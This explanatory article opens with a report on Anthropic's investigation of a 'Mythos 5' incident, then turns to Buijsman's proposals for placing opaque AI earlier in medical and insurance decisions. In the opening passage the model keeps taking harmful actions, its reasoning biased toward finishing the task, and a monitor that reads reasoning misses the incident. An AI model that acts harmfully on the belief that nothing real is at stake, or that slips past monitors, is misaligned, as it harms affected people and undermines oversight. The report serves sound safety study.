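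The explanation for Mythos 5 is less certain. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It could not establish whether the model's stated belief was genuine, and found no single cause in the model's training.

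The replays have limits. They started from records that often already contained harmful actions, another model simulated some of the responses from outside systems, and language models classified most of the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is doing its own investigation.

All of this required complete records of what the models read, wrote and did. An operator that kept only the models' reasoning would have had the least reliable part of those records. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

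### Decisions that people can explain without the system

Buijsman would avoid much of this difficulty by using opaque systems earlier in the process, so that a person can make the final decision on other grounds and explain it without mentioning the system. Buijsman gives three examples.

In the first, a system helps doctors decide whether a patient has sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting sepsis directly. The doctors order the tests and diagnose the patient from the results, which they already know how to interpret.

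This gives the patient a real explanation of the diagnosis, but it doesn't show what the doctors missed. If the system leaves out a test and the doctors rely on its list, they may never order that test, and the explanation will cover only the tests they ordered. Buijsman acknowledges that the arrangement depends on doctors remaining good at choosing tests. Because sepsis is urgent, the FDA would probably still treat the system as a device, even though the agency's guidance allows ranked lists of tests for less urgent cases.

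The second example is breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues published a trial of 55,581 women in which two radiologists and an AI system all read every scan. The researchers could then compare how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found.

| Who reads the scan | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
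| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 |
| The AI system alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI system | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the system would have caught 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, but it would have missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged, for a net gain of 11. Each scan would also have needed one radiologist instead of two. The trial could not count cancers that the system and both radiologists all missed at screening.

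Buijsman says a flag from either reader leads to further tests, but in the trial, radiologists first discussed the flagged scans and decided which women to call back. This discussion makes the decision easier to explain, because a radiologist who sees something suspicious where the system raised a flag can say what it is. If the radiologists see nothing suspicious but call the woman back anyway, the only reason they can give her is that the system flagged her scan. The follow-up tests then provide a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the flag.

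When a woman's scan is judged clear, it is harder to explain the result without mentioning the system. She was not sent for further tests because one radiologist saw nothing and the system raised no flag, and nobody can say why it didn't. She may not have lost much of an explanation, since the second radiologist whom the system replaces might not have given reasons for a clear scan either. But if she turns out to have cancer, the hospital will need to know why the system missed it.

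In the third example, a health insurer automates only approvals, so people whose claims the system approves have nothing to contest. The insurer regularly checks a sample of the automatic payments. It presents the remaining claims to employees as complicated cases that need human attention, and the employees approve a sizeable share of them.

The system still affects who gets rejected. Suppose two groups of customers each submit 1,000 valid claims. The system automatically pays 90% of the first group's claims and 70% of the second's, and employees wrongly reject 10% of the valid claims that reach them. The first group will have 10 valid claims rejected and the second will have 30. An employee can explain each of those 40 rejections without mentioning the system, even though the system made a wrongful rejection three times as likely for the second group. Checking the automatic payments wouldn't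 reveal this, because the affected claims are ones the system didn't pay. To find the problem, the insurer would have to compare how often the system pays valid claims from each group.
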